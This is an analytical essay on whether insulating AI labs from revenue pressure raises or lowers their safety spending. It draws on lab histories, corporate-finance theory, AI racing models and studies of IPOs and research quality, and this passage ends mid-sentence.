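# Does insulation from revenue pressure change how much AI labs invest in safety?

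## What revenue pressure and insulation mean for an AI lab

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, pay for safety work out of the same budgets that pay for new models, products and salaries. A lab that depends on revenue from customers may have less to spend on safety, and some founders have started companies on this premise. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, started in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing before then. In the company's founding statement, they wrote that under their business model "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

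Sutskever had made a similar claim before. In the 2015 post that launched OpenAI as a non-profit, he and Greg Brockman argued that research "free from financial obligations" could concentrate on doing good. SSI's founding statement applies the claim to a company with investors and extends it to "progress". It also commits the lab to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so the insulation covers building powerful AI as much as making it safe. The statement doesn't specify how an insulated lab divides its money between the two, which is an empirical question.

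Labs with large product businesses say they have the same priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Nearly everyone in the industry is willing to say this, so such statements don't help distinguish one lab from another, though the labs' funding arrangements might.

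### Where the pressure comes from

Revenue pressure is the need to earn money from customers soon, whether to cover costs, satisfy investors or raise the next round of funding. Part of this pressure is the work that customers create. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said his rivals use much of their computing power for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. A product also takes up the time of engineers, salespeople and the researchers who build its features. Chips and staff committed to this work are unavailable for safety research, even if nobody at the lab cares less about safety.

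Labs also face pressure from investors. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the people investing billions in AI are desperate for a return. Google and Meta became profitable within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken longer, and each further year makes the investment riskier. Jackson blamed the delay largely on computing costs. A web search costs Google almost nothing, but each chatbot question costs a lab enough that its bills grow with its popularity.

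A lab's runway is the time it can operate on the money it has. A lab with $6 billion in the bank that spends $2 billion a year more than it earns has a runway of three years. If it decides it needs twice the computing power and its annual shortfall doubles, its runway falls to eighteen months, and it must start seeking investors well before the money runs out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar reason for spending on data centres more cautiously than the technology giants. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

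Raising a lot of money does not end revenue pressure, because a lab's plans grow with its funds. Anthropic announced a $30 billion fundraise in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported an interview from the same week in which Amodei called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible", and tied it to the effort to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. A chief executive has reasons to emphasize such pressure, and Amodei also said that Anthropic does more safety work than others. Still, his concern about survival so soon after the fundraise suggests that the company judges its money against what it intends to build.

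The last source of pressure is rivals, and it is probably the hardest to escape. Amodei has said that if Anthropic holds back while others release models, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Experts outside the labs share this worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 specialists scored risks and could revise their scores after reading one another's comments. One participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when their own staff think serious harm is probable. Another revised their scores because they thought corner-cutting and haste can cause quite severe harms. The comments also include the counterargument that developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn on the whole industry. Developers could even form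 a jointly owned insurer and police each other through it. These are individual opinions, but they suggest that competition need not always reduce safety.

A lab without a product avoids only part of this competition. It does not have to match a rival's prices or release dates, but it may still want to reach superintelligence first, and it competes for the same researchers and chips. SSI, for example, still behaves like a company in a race despite having no product. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that the company planned to multiply its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

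### Four forms of insulation

Insulation is any arrangement that weakens revenue pressure. The simplest is funding from a rich patron or parent company. OpenAI began with patrons. Its first donors, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Alphabet, as a corporate owner, can provide similar insulation for Google DeepMind. A lab with such a backer doesn't have to win customers or worry about running out of money, but only as far as the backer is able and willing to fund it. By 2019 OpenAI was planning to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and it changed its structure so it could take investors' money.

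SSI is an example of a lab with venture money and no product. Fortune (2025) named Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz among its backers when it had no revenue. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, written at the company's founding, pointed out that investors have to pay for all of SSI's computing because it has nothing to sell. Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. Abram Brown of The Information, a technology news site, noted that public pension funds supply money to many of them and expect some plan for making a profit. Brown had no objection to rich individuals risking their own fortunes, but hoped that anyone who backed SSI would think of the money as a donation.

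This kind of insulation has a time limit because venture investors expect a return. The founding statement promises protection from "short-term" pressures, but investors who wait ten years still want a return large enough to make up for the wait. Some may not wait that long. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

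Founder voting control addresses a different part of the problem, which is pressure from shareholders. Each share usually carries one vote, so founders who sell most of a company can lose control of it. Dual-class shares prevent this by giving some holders, usually the founders, more votes than their share of the ownership. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, while owning a tenth of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way. Outside investors can complain about Meta's spending on AI or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote him. However, the arrangement brings in no cash, and it protects founders' control whether or not they prioritize safety.

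The remaining form of insulation binds ownership to a mission. Directors of most American companies would be on uncertain legal ground if they regularly passed up profit for the public good. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, these directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives them legal cover to delay a profitable model on safety grounds, but it does not oblige them to spend any particular sum on safety. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue them for striking the balance badly. OpenAI's 2019 structure went further on paper. It capped what investors could earn and, as *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying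 against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) described, left control with the non-profit's board.

Calling a lab "insulated" is therefore not very informative without specifying what it is insulated from. Anthropic's directors may lawfully put its mission ahead of profit, but its chief executive still describes enormous commercial pressure, because the company has to pay for computing. SSI has cash and no customers, but its investors still expect results. None of the four arrangements slows down a lab's competitors.

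### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means the money, computing power and staff time that a lab spends on alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards and monitoring. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Dangerous-capability testing checks, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards and monitoring include removing harmful material from training data, training models to resist misuse, filtering their inputs and outputs, and watching for malicious users (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

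Safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product development. One item in that catalogue is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model less harmful and also much easier to sell. An accountant could book the cost under either heading, and a lab that wants to look responsible has a reason to choose safety.

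Some safety costs also exist only because a lab has customers. Content filters use extra computing power each time they run, and a lab with no users has nobody to monitor for misuse. Other costs depend on how capable the models are. Many developers have written policies that require stronger protections once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. In 2025, according to the report, several of them applied such protections because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed one. So a lab with no products may spend less on safeguards than a commercial lab and still be just as careful.

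Even with an agreed definition, a lab's safety spending and its safety share can move in opposite directions. Safety share is safety investment divided by the lab's total money, computing power or staff. A hypothetical lab has a budget of $1 billion, all of it for research, and spends $100 million of that on safety. Two years later it has a popular product and a budget of $4 billion, of which $3 billion goes to serving customers and $1 billion to research. Safety now gets $200 million of the research money, so safety spending has doubled while safety's share of the total budget has fallen from 10% to 5%.

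| | Before the product | After the product |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Research budget | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Safety investment | $100 million | $200 million |
| Safety as a share of the total | 10% | 5% |
| Safety as a share of research | 10% | 20% |

The lab could truthfully announce that safety spending had doubled, even though the safety share had halved. If the worry is that safety work will fall behind capabilities work, the bottom row is probably the most relevant, and it went up. The level of safety spending also matters because some experiments need a minimum amount of computing power, which even a large share of a small budget won't buy.

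OpenAI's best-known safety promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, though it is easily mistaken for a share. In July 2023, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then to a safety team led by Jan Leike and Sutskever. Leike resigned in May 2024 and, Hetzner reported, accused OpenAI of failing to give the team what it had promised. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, that amount would have become a smaller fraction of its total computing power with every new data centre.

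Neither number measures the quality of safety work. A lab could spend heavily on machine "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current methods can be fragile and can damage the model's other abilities. Outsiders also can't easily check the quality of a lab's safety work. The report found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety policies, and no standardised audits.

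### Would the same lab have spent it anyway?

The causal question is whether the same lab, with the same founders, would spend more on safety if it needed no revenue. We can't observe one lab under both conditions, and comparing labs that need revenue with labs that don't is misleading because founders who already care about safety have a reason to seek insulation.

SSI fits the pattern. According to The Information, Sutskever clashed with Altman at OpenAI over whether the company was taking the necessary precautions. Hetzner quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had worked with Sutskever on an early breakthrough in image recognition, as saying that the split was between people interested in safety, who wanted significant resources for it, and people interested in profits, who didn't. Hinton is not a neutral source. But if his description is even roughly right, SSI would probably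 spend more on safety than a typical lab under any business model, because of who runs it.

This is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joined them rather than by membership itself. Suppose that insulated labs spend 15% of their budgets on safety and other labs spend 5%. If the founders of the insulated labs would have spent 12% even under revenue pressure, then insulation accounts for three of the ten percentage points and the founders' convictions account for the other seven. Separating the two effects requires knowing the 12% figure, which no one can observe.

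The bias could also make insulation look less effective than it is. Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they wanted an organisation with safety and responsibility at the forefront. The company they then built has large commercial sales. Because the commercial group also includes safety-minded founders, a comparison could find no difference between insulated and commercial labs even if insulation does help. Reputation also confounds the comparison, since very few people could raise billions without a product, and a lab that Sutskever runs differs from most others in talent as well as in funding.

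Following one lab as its funding changes avoids some of these problems, since the name, the mission and many of the staff stay the same. But the people who care most about safety may leave when the funding changes. OpenAI lost Sutskever and Leike in the same month, and any later fall in its safety spending could reflect commercial pressure, their absence, or both. Natural experiments provide cleaner evidence, because they use an accident of circumstance, in place of random assignment, to separate cause from correlation. For example, a study could use a change in the law that shields some companies from their shareholders and not others, since the companies did not choose the change.

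## Why insulation could raise safety spending or lower it

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether companies invest better without pressure from investors. Their debate was about factories and hostile takeovers, but much of it also applies to AI safety research. A lab pays for that research now, benefits late if at all, and can't easily show outsiders what it got for the money.

### Pressure to look good now

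Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that stock market pressure can lead managers to skip good investments to raise this year's profit, even when investors aren't fooled. American executives of the time often complained that the stock market made them think short term. Many academic economists dismissed the complaint. They argued that investors would work out what the company had done and the share price would fall, so a manager who cared about the share price would have no reason to do it.

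In Stein's model, investors can't observe a company's true value, so they forecast it from current earnings. Managers can raise those earnings by quietly giving up projects that would pay more later. Investors expect this and discount the earnings to allow for it. But if a manager stopped, investors would still discount the earnings, and the company would look worse than it is. So managers keep sacrificing good projects even though investors expect it.

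The model also gives the size of the distortion. A well-run company would accept any project that returns more than r, the return its shareholders require. A manager under pressure sets a higher hurdle, h:

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here π is the weight the manager puts on today's share price, and α is how strongly this year's earnings move investors' forecasts. If r is 10% and both π and α are 0.1, the hurdle is 34%, and the manager turns down a project that would return 30%. If π is zero, the hurdle drops to 10%.

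Insulation lowers π. Stein argues that cash reserves work like legal defences against a takeover, because a company that won't need to sell new shares can stop worrying about their price. Knowing that it will have to sell shares later is enough to distort a company's decisions now. This is probably the best theoretical support for SSI's claim about insulation, and it implies that a lab's runway matters more than whether it is raising money this month.

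Stein's theory applies to spending that investors can't see. He expects managers to protect items that show up clearly in the accounts, such as new factories, and to cut items that don't. An AI lab's safety research usually sits inside a much larger research budget. If the lab moves twenty people from alignment to product features, its reported research spending stays the same and its revenue goes up. Safety work may therefore be more exposed to revenue pressure than research in general.

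Start-ups feel less of this pressure, however. Their current earnings reveal little about their future, so α is close to zero, which lowers the hurdle in the example above from 34% to 22%. A money manager told Stein the analysts' joke about young technology companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But investors in a young company may watch another number instead, which for an AI lab that loses money is probably revenue growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied firms that choose between fast growth and high profit margins when stock-market investors can shift their emphasis from one to the other.

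### Work that is hard to measure or likely to fail

A related problem arises inside the company. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

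Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal version has a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure how carefully the builder works. In the model, a careless job is worthless, and effort spent on speed comes out of effort spent on care. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee. This works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and care.

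Revenue and user numbers are easier to measure than a lower chance of catastrophe. A lab that drops its sales targets could therefore get more safety work without paying extra for it, because it no longer rewards staff for competing work. This requires staff who are willing to do safety research without an added reward. The lab must also avoid replacing sales targets with capability targets, which even a lab without products can do by promoting the people whose models score highest. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should assign hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people, which would favour a separate safety team with its own terms of pay at commercial labs. This is only a partial remedy, because the lab's leaders would still decide the team's size.

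Safety research is also uncertain, and *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains why short deadlines discourage uncertain work. In its model, an employee works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. Suppose that the familiar method succeeds half the time and the new one seems likely to succeed only 40% of the time. If the new method succeeds once, however, the employee will expect it to succeed 80% of the time from then on. An employee who will be judged after one period should choose the familiar method. Over two periods, the familiar method yields 1.0 successes on average, while trying the new one first and going back to the familiar one if it fails yields 1.02.

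The best way to encourage exploration is therefore to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Under Manso's contract, an employee who fails at first and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds at first and then fails. Manso cites early empirical support from venture capital and scientific funding. A lab with years of committed money can offer this kind of contract to its alignment researchers, but a lab that needs results before its next fundraising round may not be able to.

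This reasoning applies to any exploratory research, however, including work on untested routes to superintelligence. Manso's argument implies that patient funding will lead to more long-shot research, but whether that research is about safety depends on the people choosing the projects.

### Spare cash and the people who control it

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) took a much less favourable view of insulation. Free cash flow is the money left over once a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers ought to return it to shareholders, but they have reasons to keep it, because a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay. Spending internal funds also spares them the scrutiny that comes with asking investors for money.

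Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the companies accumulated cash just as they needed to shrink. They kept exploring for oil even though, by the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent on it produced only 60 to 90 cents of value. They also bought businesses they didn't know how to run. Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon an office-equipment maker. Jensen recommended debt, because lenders can take a company to court if it doesn't pay them.

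Jensen exempts fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash from his argument, because they must keep returning to investors, who judge them each time. Most AI labs fit that description. The argument applies best to labs that have more money than they can use well, from a rich parent company or an unusually large fundraise.

Under Jensen's theory, spare money follows the tastes of whoever controls it, so insulation could raise safety spending or lower it. A founder who wants to build the biggest possible model will spend the money on that, and one who prefers what economists call a "quiet life" may do less of everything. A founder who fears a catastrophe may spend more on preventing one than shareholders would like. Jensen would count that extra spending as waste, but from the public's point of view it may be the purpose of insulation.

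### Who benefits from safety

Patience makes a lab care more about its own future, but not about anyone else's. Suppose a precaution costs a lab $10 million, will save it $4 million in ten years, and will save the rest of the world $100 million. A lab that cares only about its own finances will refuse to pay, however patient it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. Insulation can help with the problem of delay, but not with harms that are diffuse, hard to trace or borne by third parties.

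Customers can correct part of this. A business that relies on an AI system loses money when the system leaks its data or deletes its files, so it has a reason to pay more for a safer one, and Anthropic maintains that safety attracts buyers. An insurer that covers such losses has a reason to demand tests and safeguards before writing a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. A lab with no customers doesn't face this pressure, so insulation from the market could lower safety spending.

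But customers mostly pay for protection from ordinary accidents. The same paper argues that frontier AI companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to deal with rare catastrophes. Customers have little reason to pay more to reduce a risk that everyone shares, because a competitor's customers benefit equally. So commercial pressure may increase spending on filters and reliability while adding little to spending on alignment research.

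### Racing

A lab may also cut its precautions because it fears losing to a competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies might keep cutting precautions until winning is barely worth it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", e, between 0 (a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds) and 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

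If no team knows how capable anyone is, each one settles on

s = μ / (en)

or on total safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity between the five brings it down to 60%. Knowledge makes things worse in this example: when two teams know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

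The formula doesn't include the source of a team's money, and a rich patron need not change n or e. But funding could matter indirectly, by giving one team a lead. In the version where everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a team that is far enough ahead can be completely safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer lets it devote enough resources to win and still be very safe, although making computing power cheaper in general can reduce safety. There is also some behavioural evidence that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a stylised game, so this is weak evidence about companies.

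Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared the effects of racing and impatience in a model of three labs that decide how fast to develop AI while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated hazard by enough, which is about 8.3% in Gan's illustrative calibration. This figure consists of 0.25 percentage points from ordinary discounting of the future, 0.50 from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the other two, and 7.5 from the commercial prize for arriving early. If the labs stopped discounting the future entirely, the required reduction would fall only to 7.5%.

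I don't put much weight on the exact figures. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, which largely determines the result. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation: it is 91% if one removes the contest first, and 39% if one first makes each lab take into account all the danger it creates. Still, the model shows how a very patient lab could race anyway.

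It also shows that safety doesn't always rise in step with safety spending. When Gan required all three labs to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs also raised capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power from customers. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs hadn't sped up capability research.

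Patience looks more useful when labs can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, whereas Gan's labs choose one allocation and keep it. Lower discount rates make mutual restraint easier to sustain because the firms place more value on the future profits they would lose in a disaster. The firms can still end up racing, and mutual restraint breaks down if the risk of disaster is low enough. Both firms in the model are equally patient, so the result doesn't imply that insulating one lab would slow its commercial rivals.

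Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition may lead firms to release products too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A lab with a long funding runway can more easily wait and learn.

### A worked example

A small model can combine patience, outside benefits and racing. A lab has 100 units of resources and splits them between capabilities, c, and safety, s. It chooses the split that maximises

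a√c + δb√s

The square roots mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Here, a is the value of capability work to the lab, which pays off soon, and b is the part of safety's benefit that the lab itself captures. The weight the lab gives to later returns is δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as immediate returns).

At the best split, moving one unit from capabilities to safety gains nothing, so the last unit must be worth the same in both uses:

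a / (2√c) = δb / (2√s)

Rearranging gives √s / √c = δb / a, and squaring both sides gives

s / c = (δb / a)²

Suppose b is half of a. An impatient lab with δ = 0.5 has a ratio of safety to capabilities spending of (0.25)², or 0.0625, so it spends about 6 of its 100 units on safety. If insulation raises δ to 0.9, the ratio rises to 0.2025 and safety spending rises to about 17 units. If a race then doubles the value of capabilities, the ratio falls to about 0.05 and safety spending falls to about 5 units, slightly less than before insulation.

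The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A lab with 1,000 units and the same a, b and δ spends ten times as much on safety as a lab with 100, but the share is the same. So in this model, a large fundraise increases the safety share only if it changes the lab's patience or priorities.

Different forms of insulation would affect different terms. Cash reserves raise δ. A legally binding mission could raise b by requiring directors to count benefits to other people. Founder control replaces the shareholders' values of a, b and δ with the founder's, which is a version of Jensen's point.

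In the model, capabilities pay off sooner than safety, which is a reasonable assumption for a company with a product. A lab without a product has to wait for both. If δ multiplies both terms, it cancels, so the ratio becomes (b / a)² and safety gets 20 units no matter how patient the lab is. On this view, having no product helps because it removes the early reward for capability work, and making the investors more patient has no further effect.

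The model also assumes that safety work does not help sell products. Suppose instead that it brings in some immediate revenue, worth k per unit on the same scale, so the ratio becomes ((k + δb) / a)². If k = a/4, even the impatient commercial lab spends 20 units on safety, as much as the product-free lab, which has no customers to provide that revenue.

| Lab | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Impatient, with a product | 6% |
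| Patient, with a product | 17% |
| Patient, with a product, in a race | 5% |
| No product, any degree of patience | 20% |
| Impatient, with a product that sells better if it is safer | 20% |

I picked the inputs for illustration, and different ones could reverse the order of the last two rows. A lab with customers would outspend the product-free lab if those customers cared a lot about safety, and would spend much less than it if they didn't care.

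The calculation also omits the resources that commercial labs use to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats this as a third use of the same chips. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so serving them is a substantial cost but not the largest one. If serving customers were worth as much to the patient lab as capability work is, safety's share of the total would fall from 17% to 9%, but the ratio of safety to capabilities would stay the same.

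The independence from budget size is also partly an artefact of assuming that returns diminish at the same rate in both uses. That assumption fails where a safety experiment needs a minimum amount of computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. Where safety work also makes models more capable, c and s overlap.

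### Telling the explanations apart

If Stein's account is correct, safety work should shrink as a lab approaches a fundraising round or a share sale, and the cuts should fall on work that outsiders can't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that dropping revenue targets will do little for safety if the lab keeps capability targets. Manso's theory suggests looking at the type of research more than the amount. A well-insulated lab should run longer and riskier projects, but only if its funders have committed to keep paying after early failures.

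Jensen's theory implies that safety spending should vary more among insulated labs than among commercial ones, because each insulated lab follows its founder's tastes. It also implies that a change of leader should affect safety spending more than a change of funding. If customers do much to discipline labs, labs without products should spend less than commercial ones on safeguards and reliability, but about the same on research into catastrophic risks. If racing between labs is the main influence on safety spending, even insulated labs should spend less as their nearest rival catches up.

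Some observations will fit several of these accounts. A lab that takes investors' money and then cuts its safety team might be responding to the investors, or to the rival whose progress made it need the money. Labs that face mainly one of these pressures are more informative. Examples are a lab with a comfortable lead that is about to run out of cash, and a lab with plenty of cash that has just lost its lead.

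## Studies of stock-market pressure and long-term research

The best tests of these theories come from ordinary companies, and most involve the stock market, where the start of the pressure is easy to date. Once a company lists its shares, it reports its profits every quarter to investors who can sell immediately. If Stein's theory is right, research with a distant payoff should decline after the listing.

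### Companies that listed and companies that nearly did

Comparing a company's research before and after its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, is a misleading way to measure the effect of going public. Bernstein (2017) showed in *Innovator's Dilemma*, a plain-language account of his research, that the quality of technology companies' patents starts to fall two years before the IPO and keeps falling for five years afterwards. But companies may choose to list just after their research has gone unusually well, in which case its quality would have returned to normal even without an IPO.

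*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) avoids this problem by studying only companies that had tried to list. An American company that wants to go public files a registration document with the regulator, then spends a few months marketing its shares. About a fifth of companies withdraw. The 2011 working-paper version covers 1,488 companies with patents that completed a listing between 1985 and 2003, and 323 that withdrew and stayed private.

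That comparison is still unfair, because a company might withdraw when its prospects are poor. Bernstein therefore used an instrument, something that makes some companies more likely to list but has no other connection with their research. The instrument was the change in NASDAQ, a technology-heavy stock index, in the two months after each filing. Companies often call off an IPO if the market drops. On average, the index had risen by 3% for companies that completed their listing and fallen by 6% for those that withdrew. A company can't predict these movements when it files, so whether they lead it to list or withdraw is partly a matter of chance.

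The working paper explains the method with three imaginary types of company. "Sure things" have the best research prospects and list whatever the market does. "Long shots" have the worst prospects and always withdraw. "Sensitive" companies are in between and list only if the market rises. Suppose sure things would produce research of quality 9 if they stayed private, long shots 6 and sensitive companies 7, and that listing lowers quality by 2.

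| Type of company | If NASDAQ rises | If NASDAQ falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | Lists, quality 7 | Lists, quality 7 |
| Sensitive | Lists, quality 5 | Withdraws, quality 7 |
| Long shot | Withdraws, quality 6 | Withdraws, quality 6 |
| Average quality | 6 | 6.67 |
| Share that list | Two thirds | One third |

In the table, listing lowers quality by 2, but the three listed outcomes and the three withdrawn ones both average 6.33. The averages match because better companies are more likely to list, which hides the damage. The true effect can be recovered with the instrument, by comparing the columns instead. When the market rises, average quality is 0.67 lower and an additional third of the companies list, and dividing −0.67 by one third gives −2.

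In a working paper, Bernstein compares companies that listed with companies that withdrew their plans to list. A simple comparison shows no difference in patent quality, but an instrumental-variable estimate shows a large one. In the published version, Bernstein estimates that going public reduces the quality of a company's patents by 40% over five years. Quality here means how often later patents cite them, relative to other patents of the same year and technology. The number of patents doesn't change. Bernstein concludes that listed companies move their research towards more conventional projects.

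According to Bernstein's 2017 account, inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave if their company listed, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%. In the working paper, the leavers had been producing better patents than the stayers before the IPO. Listed companies hired replacements and bought other companies. In the published study, patents acquired through these purchases make up almost a third of the total portfolio in the five years after listing, and they are better than those the companies produced themselves.

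### What would break the design

The method fails if a market fall affects research in some way other than by stopping an IPO. For example, a fall might make it harder for engineers to find jobs elsewhere, so they stay and do good work. Even a small effect of this kind would distort the estimate. In the working paper, companies were about 11 percentage points less likely to list if the market movement after they filed was among the worst 25% that year. The method divides by this 0.11, which multiplies any other effect of the fall by about nine. A market fall that improved research by 1% through another route would therefore look like a 9% loss from listing.

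Bernstein checked the design in several ways. Companies that experienced a sharp market fall were similar, at the time of filing, to others that filed in the same year. Market movements in the two months after a company had made its decision did not predict the quality of its later research, as they should have if the market mattered in some other way. The result also held when Bernstein excluded companies that filed during the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000. To address the job-market problem, Bernstein looked only at inventors who appeared at a new employer at least three years after the filing, and the effect of listing on departures got larger. These checks make the design fairly convincing, though no test can rule out every other way the market might have affected the results.

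Listing also changes several things at once, which is a harder problem for this question. The company faces public shareholders, but it also raises money, and its early employees can sell their shares and leave rich. Bernstein's estimate measures the combined effect. One finding points to shareholder pressure in particular. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that patent quality fell much more at companies where different people were chief executive and board chair. A chief executive who also chairs the board is usually better protected from shareholders. But companies choose their own board structures, so the instrument doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups.

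A newer study, *The effects of going public on firm profitability and strategy* (2025), also compares completed IPOs with withdrawn ones, using market returns as an instrument, but suggests a less worrying interpretation. Across 16 European countries, listing made companies more profitable, and they increased their sales per employee and entered more countries. The study attributes this to easier access to money and a shift towards selling. On this reading, a newly listed company does less adventurous research because it finally has the money to sell what it has already invented. That could be a sensible decision rather than a sacrifice to please the market. However, the reason may matter little to an AI lab's safety team if its colleagues move to sales either way.

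### Meeting the quarterly target

Other studies look at pressure on companies that are already listed. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's quarterly profit, and the share price can fall if profit is below the forecast. Research is easy to cut in response, because companies generally have to record it as a cost immediately, while its benefits come later.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 companies about what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

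| Executives who agreed that their company might | Listed companies | Listed technology companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance | 79.9% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |

Only 7.9% of those at listed companies would change their accounting assumptions instead. The survey took place soon after the Enron scandal, when executives were nervous about anything that looked like accounting manipulation. In interviews, executives gave an explanation very close to Stein's theory, saying that investors assume a well-run company can always find enough money to hit its target, so a miss suggests hidden trouble. One finance chief compared a miss to seeing one cockroach and concluding that there are hundreds more behind the walls.

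Staying off the stock market may not be enough to insulate a company from pressure. The figures for private companies are at least as high as those for listed companies, although only 46 private companies replied and the differences may be due to chance. Private companies also have targets, and their executives were especially likely to mention loan conditions. An AI lab that borrows to build data centres might face similar conditions.

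Only about 10% of the people approached for the survey replied, and they answered a hypothetical question about what their company "might" do. The first option also combines research with advertising and maintenance, so the answers don't show how many executives would cut research or by how much.

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found that companies that just met their forecasts had slower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards. One sign of manipulation is that many more companies just meet their forecasts than just miss them, since luck alone would produce about as many of each. Managers who just missed received lower pay, which gives them a personal reason to cut research spending. An earlier version of the study covered around 4,000 listed companies from 1983 to 2010, according to Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic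 growth*.

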